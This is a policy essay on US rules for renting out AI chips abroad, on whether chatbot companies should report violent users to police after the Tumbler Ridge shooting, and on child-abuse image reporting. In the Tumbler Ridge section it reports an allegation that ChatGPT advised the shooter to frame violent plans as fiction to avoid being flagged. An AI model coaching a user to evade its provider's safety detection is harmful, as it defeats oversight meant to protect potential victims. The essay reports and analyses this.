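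Operators also have to add up the TPP of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 more in Japan, each site has about 6.3 million TPP and the two together have 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence only if the two sites are linked.

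How to count several customers is less obvious, and cloud providers with many small customers need to know. Suppose ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to the access that covered companies receive, which suggests adding the ten together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as more than 12 million TPP supplied to "a" covered company, and on that wording none of the ten would exceed the limit.

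The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if someone uses the remote access to train or supply models for covered companies. If a model host in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and sells chatbot access to a bank in Shanghai, the data centre that rents out the chips could therefore fall under the rule, even though the bank rents none itself. The host's other customers, most of whom may be Singaporean, use the same chips.

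### Who needs a licence

A supplier needs a licence if it knows, when it ships the chips, that they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than the limit to covered companies. As in the 2024 proposal, a supplier counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true.

An operator may need a licence later, even if it had no part in buying the chips. Suppose a data centre in Japan installs 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. No chip moves, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, and export law controls such transfers. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for operators with American headquarters. Putting US chips inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule either, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim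 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Operators that were already over the limit before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. Taken literally, the rule means that an application still pending on that date would not be enough. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a business that must keep buying newer chips.

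The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without falling under this rule. The 2024 proposal would have covered that kind of customer.

A separate licence requirement covers chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It applies regardless of who will use the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. In the other five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the shipments are reported.

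### The reports and records

The rule's information duties are easy to confuse with its licences, but they differ in who acts and in whether the government sees anything:

| Duty | Who acts | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | The supplier of chips to an exempt American recipient in the five countries | The parties, their parents, the product and the quantity | The bureau |
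| Recommender filing | The exporter relying on the exception for recommender systems | The arrangement with the data centre | The bureau |
| Customer-check records | The supplier, using information from the data centre | The data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who owns its customers | The supplier's own files, open to the bureau |
| Notice about later use | The supplier | A warning that a later change of use may need a licence | The company receiving the chips |
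| Voluntary self-disclosure | A company that may have broken the older rules | The past violation | The bureau |

The monthly report is the most conventional of these. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists its contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product's name and export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due by the first business day of the following month, so a shipment on Monday 30 November 2026 would have had to be reported by the next day. According to Katten's summary, the American recipients must report, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster both place the duty on the supplier.

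A supplier can fill in nearly all of this from its order records, except for the additional end users, whom only the recipient may know. The bureau can use the reports to work out how many chips should be in each place and send someone to count them, but it can't learn how the chips are being used.

The rule exempts computing power that covered companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks a shop's products or a social network's posts. The bureau considers these systems a smaller threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and it must not generate new content. Anyone who uses the exception must report doing so, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

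The same chip can rank videos or train a language model. Even an operator that detected training would not know what kind of model it was for, because companies train recommender systems too. For now the operator will probably rely on what the customer says. The filing at least gives the bureau a statement to investigate, and a company that has filed a false one can't easily claim it misunderstood.

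The rule does not require regular reports on covered companies' rentals below 12 million TPP. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips, and no operator would be over the limit unless the customer's own software linked the sites closely enough for their chips to count together. Training one large model this way would be hard, but running finished models would be easy because each site could serve different users. Only the bureau could add up the ten rentals, but no one is required to report them to it.

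### When a data centre cannot describe its customers

To show that it did not know about a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to the bureau. If the data centre declines or is unable to provide enough information, that is a red flag, and the supplier is presumed to know about the forbidden use. The supplier then needs a licence to go ahead unless it can resolve the red flag.

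Suppose a server builder has an order for 2,000 H100s from a data-centre operator in Japan. The operator rents the whole building to a Japanese cloud provider, which sells some of the capacity through a reseller. The operator can truthfully answer that the cloud provider is its only customer, but the rule also covers indirect access, and the reseller may be supplying a company whose owners are in Shenzhen. If the operator can say nothing about who uses the chips through the cloud provider or the reseller, the server builder is presumed to know of a forbidden use, just as if the operator had refused to answer.

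The server builder will therefore insist on a better answer, which the operator can get only from the cloud provider. The next lease will probably require the cloud provider to identify its customers and their owners, and the cloud provider will need the same promise from the reseller. Because the licence depends on quantity, everyone in the chain also has to pass on how many chips covered companies use, and the operator has to add up the figures across linked sites. The duty to warn recipients about later changes of use means that the sales documents have to address chip use from the start.

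The presumption makes it riskier for a supplier not to ask the question than to ask it. The presumption also gives the United States influence over foreign operators and resellers it could not easily inspect or fine, because these companies need the chips and the supplier needs their answers.

But the presumption treats an operator that is hiding something the same as a landlord that never had reason to know its tenant's customers. It also requires companies to give commercially valuable customer information to a supplier that may sell to their competitors. Reporting directly to the government would avoid the second problem.

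Suppliers will also have to decide how much information is enough. A cautious supplier may demand passports and ownership charts from every customer, while another may accept a signed statement. The checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries, which is wider than the licence trigger. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in Germany could therefore face questions about a small Chinese shareholder. Jones Day's summary treats ownership as part of the trigger itself. If suppliers adopt that reading, they may turn away customers even when no licence is needed to serve them.

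A supplier's records can be complete but wrong, because a customer that uses a front company can supply convincing documents. A supplier that collected those documents in good faith has a much better defence than one that received no answer, so the rule rewards complete records more reliably than accurate ones. The bureau can correct some mistakes by informing a company that particular items going to a particular person or place need a licence.

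### Disclosing past rentals

The bureau also says that the 2023 controls already required a licence when a covered company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which it takes to mean using more than half of the total computing power. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", in which they report their own violation to the bureau.

A data centre can pass one test and fail the other, because the older control, as the bureau reads it, looks at the share of the computing power and the new one at the amount:

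| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to a Chinese company | More than half? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | No | Yes |

To keep serving its customer after 17 February 2027, the operator with 1,500 rented chips must apply for a licence, and its application will reveal an arrangement that the bureau considers to have been illegal from the start. If it also discloses the past rental, it may be treated more leniently but will concede a legal point that it might have won. If it stops serving the customer and says nothing, it risks an investigation later.

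Companies face some pressure to make voluntary self-disclosures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) revised the self-disclosure procedure and the penalty guidelines. According to Crowell's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024), the rule added three earlier policy memoranda to the regulations, each of which discussed the benefits of disclosing and the risks of not disclosing.

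It is doubtful that the 2023 controls covered rentals. The National Law Review article objects that the bureau is making its prohibition retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Earlier official statements support these objections. In June 2026, five months before the rule, the bureau issued guidance confirming that its chip controls apply based on where a company is headquartered, wherever in the world it operates. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop their ongoing use of the chips, "until further notice". That assurance covered only activities consistent with the export rules, so it did not settle whether the controls covered rentals, but an operator could reasonably have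 found it reassuring.

The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and its reading of the older control has some basis. If a company builds a data centre abroad and a single Chinese customer takes all the capacity, the chips are in an ordinary sense "for" that customer. It is harder to argue that operators should have known about the 50% threshold in 2023.

### Does the bureau have the power to do this?

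The most basic objection is that export law covers goods, software and technology, and that renting out computing power transfers none of them. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's own earlier advice to that effect. A cloud customer receives the results of a calculation, but the chip does not move.

Supporters of the rule can answer that it controls what people do with exported chips, and that the bureau has long restricted exports for particular uses. This argument is strongest for a new shipment, where a supplier sends a physical product for a known use. It is weaker when an operator changes customers after delivery, because it then depends on treating the change as a transfer. It is weakest for existing services, where the chips have already arrived and their use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for these operators. It adds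 that the 90-day duty applies to "significant" computing power without specifically defining the word for that purpose, though the bureau apparently means more than 12 million TPP.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, makes the bureau's position harder to defend. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would expand the bureau's authority to cover foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when the rule appeared. The bureau had supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers that it apparently thought it needed the new power. The bureau's support is some evidence of this but does not prove it, since an agency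 may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

If the bill passed, it would remove much of the doubt about authority. It could also cover computing power inside the United States, which the November rule does not. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advises cloud companies to expect more customer verification and to document individual transactions.

Commerce issued the rule, but the official announcement describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

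### First responses

In the first weeks, law firms published mostly practical advice. Katten told operators to check whether any customers were owned or controlled from the listed countries, and to decide which existing arrangements would need a licence by the February deadline. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* recommended that suppliers watch for changes of use after delivery, a period many compliance programs do not cover. Holland & Knight advised companies to prepare for enforcement inquiries. These steps follow fairly directly from the rule's terms, although law firms have a commercial interest in making a new rule sound demanding.

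Morrison Foerster suggested that operators with several sites consider whether the bureau would treat those sites as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves covered companies from the rest. Separation would make the chips easier to count, but it could also let an operator keep each site just under the 12 million TPP limit while supplying as much in total as before. The firm identified the limit and the method of adding up sites as the main subjects for public comments, which the bureau could use to close this gap or raise the limit.

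Host countries have their own reasons to collect information, since the bureau has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. According to a later entry on PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), four days after the rule took effect the United States added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. The additions may be unrelated to remote access.

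Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) in The Vanguard USA, a small news site. If Malaysia shared the figures, the bureau could compare them with suppliers' monthly reports. A data centre with far fewer chips or much lower power use than its deliveries imply would be a good place to inspect.

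## Reporting users of AI models to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, according to DW. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over messages about violence and decided not to tell the police.

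The chip rules concern who rents computing power, while Tumbler Ridge raised the question of what a company should do about what people type into a chatbot.

### What OpenAI knew and what it changed

OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). They decided against it. OpenAI later said it refers users to the police only when there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the account did not appear to meet this threshold. Seek Your Sounds reported that a police visit can itself be distressing, which is a further reason for caution.

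The public still knows little about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which is investigating the attack, says that every company it sent a request to has complied.

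Mother Jones, an American magazine, published what it described as details of the chats that same month. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* summarises them. The banned account had allegedly discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, on which ChatGPT allegedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article. If the article is accurate, OpenAI's staff saw a named target in the chats in 2025 and still concluded that the account did not meet the threshold.

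OpenAI found the second account only after the police had published the shooter's name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company contacted the RCMP after the attack, but the provincial government complains that OpenAI did not mention the account when it met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting planned beforehand. OpenAI asked the officials for an RCMP contact a day later.

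BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes a letter of 26 February in which OpenAI told Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it would refer the same account to the police if the account were discovered today. OpenAI had revised its referral criteria over the previous months, with advice from mental-health, behavioural and police experts. The new criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and specialists help review difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. By September, OpenAI was in touch with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had undertaken a review of past cases, but the minister's office said it was too early to call these steps sufficient.

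BetaKit's coverage of the letter does not include the number of users OpenAI reports to the police, which matters for judging the decision of June 2025. If OpenAI's staff debate whether to report five accounts a year, they could have reported all five with little downside, but if they debate 50,000, OpenAI may be reporting a great many harmless people under its new criteria.

### Suspicion, risk and imminence

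An existing EU reporting duty might apply to AI cloud and model-hosting providers. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers any hosting service that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities, whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and must hand over all relevant information it has. In Germany, the BKA, a federal police office, receives these notices. The duty has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to all other hosting services since February 2024.

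The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. A download site such as Hugging Face clearly fits this definition, because it stores the models its users upload. ChatGPT only arguably fits, because it stores its users' conversations but also writes half of each one. Article 18 therefore applies more clearly to download sites, which receive no prompts and will hardly ever come across a threat, than to OpenAI, which will receive threats in ChatGPT conversations.

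The article also doesn't specify which offences count or what information a company has to send. When the European Commission consulted on the article between November 2025 and January 2026, it acknowledged these gaps in its questionnaire, which appears in BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*. According to the Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026), it also wanted examples of how companies work out which country's police to tell.

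Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a social network or chatbot company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

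The police guidelines in section 17 of the proposed Digital Safety Act are worded as what a chatbot company "should" do. They fall outside the company's duty to act responsibly, which consists of obeying sections 49 to 57 and certain orders from the regulator. A company that ignored the guidelines therefore might not face the maximum penalty, which is C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm network GALA. Section 51 does impose a firm duty when a user expresses an intention to kill or injure someone. The chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Section 52 lets the regulator add further measures for such emergencies, so a stricter reporting duty could perhaps come later by regulation.

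The four wordings would treat the same user differently. Suppose someone describes in detail an attack on a named shopping mall but gives no date. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported OpenAI's old threshold in slightly different words from those in the Canadian coverage, and the difference would change the outcome:

| Wording | Key words | Force | The user with a target but no date |
|---|---|---|---|
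| OpenAI's 2025 threshold, as reported in Canada | "imminent and credible risk" | Company policy | Probably no report |
| The same threshold in The Standard | "credible or imminent plan" | Company policy | Report, if the plan is credible |
| Article 18 | "suspicion" of a crime that is "likely to take place" | Legal duty | Probably a report |
| Bill C-34 | "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" | Guideline | Report |

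A threat is credible if the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if it is about to happen. Imminence seems a poor test for a company that reads messages months before anything happens. Suppose a reviewer in June 2025 had somehow known the exact date of the Tumbler Ridge attack. The attack was eight months away, so it was not imminent in the ordinary sense, and under a rule requiring both conditions the reviewer should still have said nothing. OpenAI still referred to "an imminent and credible risk" in its letter while relaxing what counts as evidence of one, so it may now be applying the word "imminent" quite loosely.

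Bill C-34 would set a much lower threshold. Grounds to suspect a risk of violence would be enough, even if the provider did not think violence likely or was not sure that a risk existed. Read literally, this would cover a lot of angry talk. The regulator could narrow this standard in its guidelines, and section 18 would require it to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

Neither law requires a company to look for threats. Article 18 applies once the company "becomes aware" of a possible threat, and under section 12 of the Canadian bill, operators need not search for harmful content, except possibly child-abuse material. A company that reads less of what its users write therefore has less to report, as does a cloud provider that never builds a classifier.

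The Canadian bill would require social networks to tell the regulator what criteria they use for contacting the police, how often they have done so and which forces they contacted. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault lists similar disclosures among the duties of all regulated services, which include chatbots.

Bill C-34 was not yet law at the end of September 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would deal with AI safety during the session but did not make clear whether he meant this bill, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general said in June that the bill fell short of what the province had asked for, and in September she requested a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by CityNews, thinks the change is unnecessary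 because existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough.

On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The complaint makes eight claims under California law, centred on an alleged duty to warn the police. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the province wins, American companies could face a reporting duty that no legislature wrote, and they would have to infer from the judgment when they must report.

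### Arguments about a legal duty

One argument for a duty to report is that no organisation other than OpenAI had seen the messages. Its staff had to weigh the user's privacy against other people's lives, with no public standard to follow and no outside check on their decision. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Solomon as saying that internal review alone is not enough when public safety is at stake. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for reporting.

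The user's second account is another argument for a duty to report. OpenAI banned the only account it was watching without reporting her to the police, then failed to notice when she came back. The police could have done more, for instance by speaking to her family. But nobody can show that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February, and the police would have received it along with every other referral OpenAI made under the same standard.

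Michael Geist, an internet law specialist at the University of Ottawa, objects that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees little difference between an email and a chat with a machine. OpenAI already scans conversations, so a reporting duty would arguably affect only what happens to the few it finds alarming. But Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, says AI companies already hold very sensitive information and have wide discretion over it, and he thinks mandatory sharing with the police makes this existing problem worse.

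Bill C-34 seems inconsistent with Geist's comparison. It exempts private messages on social networks but not conversations with chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that the exemption is meant to protect privacy and focus the bill on content that can spread publicly and quickly. Conversations with chatbots don't spread publicly either. One argument for treating them differently is that the company's own product takes part in the conversation and may be encouraging the violence. But that seems a better reason to regulate what the chatbot says than to report what the user says.

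The other worry is that these systems will flag innocent users. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, said in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any such system has to distinguish role-play and discussion of fantasies from serious intent. He recalled that automatic systems for reporting child-abuse images had flagged parents who photographed their child in the bath. As with training runs, genuine attackers are so rare that most flags would probably be false. Leyton-Brown still thinks society is entitled to regulate this and should not leave it to private companies.

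The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly against know-your-customer checks and reporting for AI. It gives the example of two people who enter the same prompt, asking a model to map the services that a network exposes to the internet. One is testing a rural hospital's defences, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The lab can't tell them apart without knowing more about them, and if it asks, the honest user will tell the truth and the criminal will lie. A lab that faces penalties for missing the criminal would "rationally flag every borderline case".

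The institute has two further objections:

- The records would be dangerous in themselves. Descriptions of thousands of companies' security work would show a thief where the weak points are.
- Researchers and journalists who ask how attacks work, so that they can defend against them or write about them, may stop asking if they know that the government might read their questions. Or they may move to downloadable models, where no American lab can see them.

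The hospital example is about hacking, where innocent and guilty users send identical requests. Threats of violence usually come with more context, such as a grievance, a place, or a question about weapons. But ChatGPT allegedly advised Van Rootselaar to present everything as fiction, which would make a would-be killer's messages look like a novelist's. The Cato Institute accepts identity checks in one case, when a lab gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems.

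### What happened when therapists had to warn

A reporting duty might also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts who knows that a chatbot may report them could keep quiet, and might lose the chance of being talked out of violence. There is no direct evidence on this for chatbots, but psychotherapists have worked under a similar duty since the 1970s.

In the late 1960s, Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him detained, but a superior decided to release him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents* that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa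 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) reports that all but 13 states eventually passed statutes on the subject, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

These duties are mostly narrower than the proposals for AI. Arizona's statute applies only when a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim, apparently intends to carry out the threat, and is able to do so. A plan to attack whoever is in a shopping mall on some unknown day would probably not qualify.

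The economist Griffin Edwards tested whether the laws saved lives. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, an earlier and longer version, sets out the method in detail. States adopted their laws in different years, so he could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its own law while using the other states to allow for national trends. In simplified form, he estimated

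log of homicide rate = a × (warning required) + b × (warning permitted) + state effect + year effect + other factors

The first two terms in brackets equal 1 when a state has that kind of law in a given year and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for whatever makes one state permanently more violent than another, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. The other factors include unemployment, police spending, alcohol taxes, suicide rates and a separate trend for each state. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, a value of about 0.05 for *a* means about 5% more homicides. The data come from death certificates from 1981 to 2003.

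The effect was about seven percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws work through threats against people the patient knows. Laws a state had not yet passed did not predict its current homicides. The laws also had almost no apparent effect on manslaughter, robbery, larceny or car theft, so the result probably does not just reflect a general rise in crime.

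Edwards recommends that states repeal the laws that require a warning, or make the warning discretionary. He found no significant effect for laws that only permit a warning, but his estimate was too imprecise to establish that they are harmless.

The 5% figure is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites British research in which people with recent contact with mental-health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by patients would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. For killings by people other than strangers, where the estimated increase is roughly 12%, killings by patients would have had to more than double. Edwards replies that the relevant group is bigger, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. That makes the estimates more plausible, but they are still large for a rule that applies only to patients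 who make a serious threat.

Crack cocaine also makes the period difficult to study. It drove many city homicides in the 1980s, and Edwards had to build a measure of its use from drug deaths in the earlier years and federal arrests in the later ones. If crack spread differently in the states that adopted compulsory laws, it could account for part of the 5%. The laws had no effect on robbery, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Legal researchers also disagree about which states belong in which group, and with only 50 states to compare, moving a few could affect the result.

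Edwards also did not observe why homicides rose. Patients may have kept their worst thoughts to themselves, or therapists may have turned away risky patients to avoid being sued. He cites surveys in which 25% and 60% of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to talk, but notes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

If the explanation is that patients stopped confiding in their therapists, chatbot users might hold back too, although they would probably be less aware of the duty, because therapists usually explain it at the first session and few people read a chatbot's terms of use. Chatbot users would also lose less by holding back, because a chatbot is a doubtful substitute for treatment. If therapists instead turned risky patients away, the closest equivalent is a company that quickly bans alarming users to protect itself, as OpenAI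 did in June 2025, before any law required it to report them.

People thinking of suicide are probably the largest group that a reporting duty could frighten off. The police guidelines in Bill C-34 would cover only harm to "another individual", so they would not normally apply to suicidal users, who would see a referral to a crisis line. Users might not understand this distinction, so a chatbot company could state it in the same message as the referral.

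## Online platforms' reports of child sexual abuse material

American online companies have had to report sexual images of children, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), since 1998, so there is much more evidence about this duty than about reporting violent chatbot users. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs largely with government money. NCMEC passes the reports on to police in the United States and abroad.

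### A duty to report without a duty to search

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, imposes the duty on social networks, cloud providers and other companies that carry or store users' material. A company must report an apparent crime "as soon as reasonably possible" after it obtains "actual knowledge" of it. It may also report a planned crime, but doesn't have to. "Actual knowledge" looks like a narrower test than "knowledge" in the US export rules, where awareness of a high probability is enough.

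At first, the duty mainly covered making, sharing and possessing CSAM. The REPORT Act of 2024 added the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, and raised the fines, which had been capped at $300,000. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. For smaller companies, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000.

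The law does not require companies to look for CSAM. According to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), Congress could not have required it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and courts usually consider a search without a warrant unreasonable. The amendment does not bind a private company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. But if Congress ordered the search, the company would become the government's agent, and courts could exclude whatever it found, which would make offenders harder to convict.

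Defendants have repeatedly argued that companies act as government agents when they scan for CSAM. Courts have disagreed, because the law expressly disclaims any duty to search and companies have business reasons for removing the material. Millions of reports a year therefore depend on voluntary searches, which companies can stop without breaking this law.

The Fourth Amendment also limits what happens after a company reports. In 2016, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Ackerman* that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. NCMEC therefore stopped opening files bound for American police unless the reporting company had viewed them or they were public. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court required police to get a warrant before opening an unviewed file, even if software had matched it to a known image. Two other appeals courts had already ruled the opposite.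 NCMEC also avoided giving companies written advice on filling in reports, because defence lawyers could present it as government instructions.

Unlike the 2024 cloud proposal, the reporting duty does not conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because the act has an exception for CyberTipline reports.

### From an automated match to a detective

Suppose a man uploads a known abuse image to an online storage account. The storage company's software calculates a perceptual hash, a string of digits that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image, and compares it with a list of hashes of known images. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

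The software treats two strings as a match if they differ in few enough places. With some hashing systems, the company chooses how many differences to allow. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies of known images, but also flags more unrelated pictures.

Some companies send reports automatically, without anyone looking at the image. A box on the report form records whether someone at the company viewed the entire file. NCMEC's instructions for its automated reporting system require only the type of incident and its date and time. Police also need the file, the identity of the person who uploaded it, and the internet address they used.

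NCMEC works out where the uploader probably is and looks for earlier reports with the same email or internet address. It then sends the Ohio report to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. This can take minutes if the image belongs to a known series, or a few days if an analyst has to look at the report.

If the storage company has not marked an image as viewed or public, an officer at the task force will generally get a warrant before opening it. In 2023, task forces received 591,917 reports that NCMEC considered actionable and that had at least one file attached. Grossman and colleagues learned from NCMEC's data that in 40% of these reports, the company had not marked any file as viewed or public. The officer may then need a subpoena to find out who was using the internet address and another warrant for the rest of the account. A local detective might visit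 the house only after these steps.

Many companies used to keep the reported material for only 90 days, the legal minimum, and some deleted it before the police asked for it. The REPORT Act extended the minimum to a year.

### What the yearly totals count

The number of reports rose more than thirtyfold in nine years and then fell sharply:

| Year | Reports to the CyberTipline |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.1 million |
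| 2017 | 10.2 million |
| 2020 | 21.8 million |
| 2023 | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million |

Much of the fall in 2024 came from a change in counting. When thousands of people shared the same shocking video, a company used to file a separate report about each person. NCMEC began to let companies bundle such reports into one. It estimated that the 20.5 million reports in 2024 covered 29.2 million separate incidents. Bundling would then account for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop, and the remaining 7 million or so would be a fall in incidents that bundling doesn't explain.

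Bundling also makes it harder to tell whether reports have become more useful. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on, and "informational" if it doesn't or if the image has gone viral. In 2022, 49% of reports were actionable. In 2025, NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, so about 81% were referrals. The two figures add up to more than the year's total, and NCMEC does not explain why. Companies may have started writing better reports, but bundling would have raised the percentage anyway by removing many viral images from the count.

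Even after bundling, the number of reports does not measure the number of offenders or victims. Belgium's federal police once received more than 500 reports about one person in five months. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

The REPORT Act had a clearer effect. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the Act. Reporting these crimes had previously been voluntary, so many had probably gone unreported, though some of the new reports may be useless.

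### What investigators can do with the reports

Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people. These included 15 current and former employees of online companies, 13 people with police experience in the US or abroad, 12 people from civil society, eight NCMEC employees, seven federal civil servants, four defence lawyers and two prosecutors. The researchers also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where they watched an analyst process reports. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk. All the participating companies looked for CSAM to some extent, so the interviews provide less information about companies that don't.

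The main problem was that police could not tell which reports mattered. Of two reports that each described a person uploading one image, one might lead nowhere and the other to someone who was abusing a child. In one case, a report about a single image led to the arrest of five people, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. A task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year and cannot investigate them all this thoroughly.

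Incomplete reports make the choice harder. One company at first gave only the internet addresses from which users had logged in, not the one used for the upload. Many reports leave out the time zone of the incident, which police need to trace an internet address. Another company lists the dates of password changes in every report. A detective noticed that these dates sometimes suggested someone had hacked the account, but the company never said so. He felt obliged to investigate the owner anyway.

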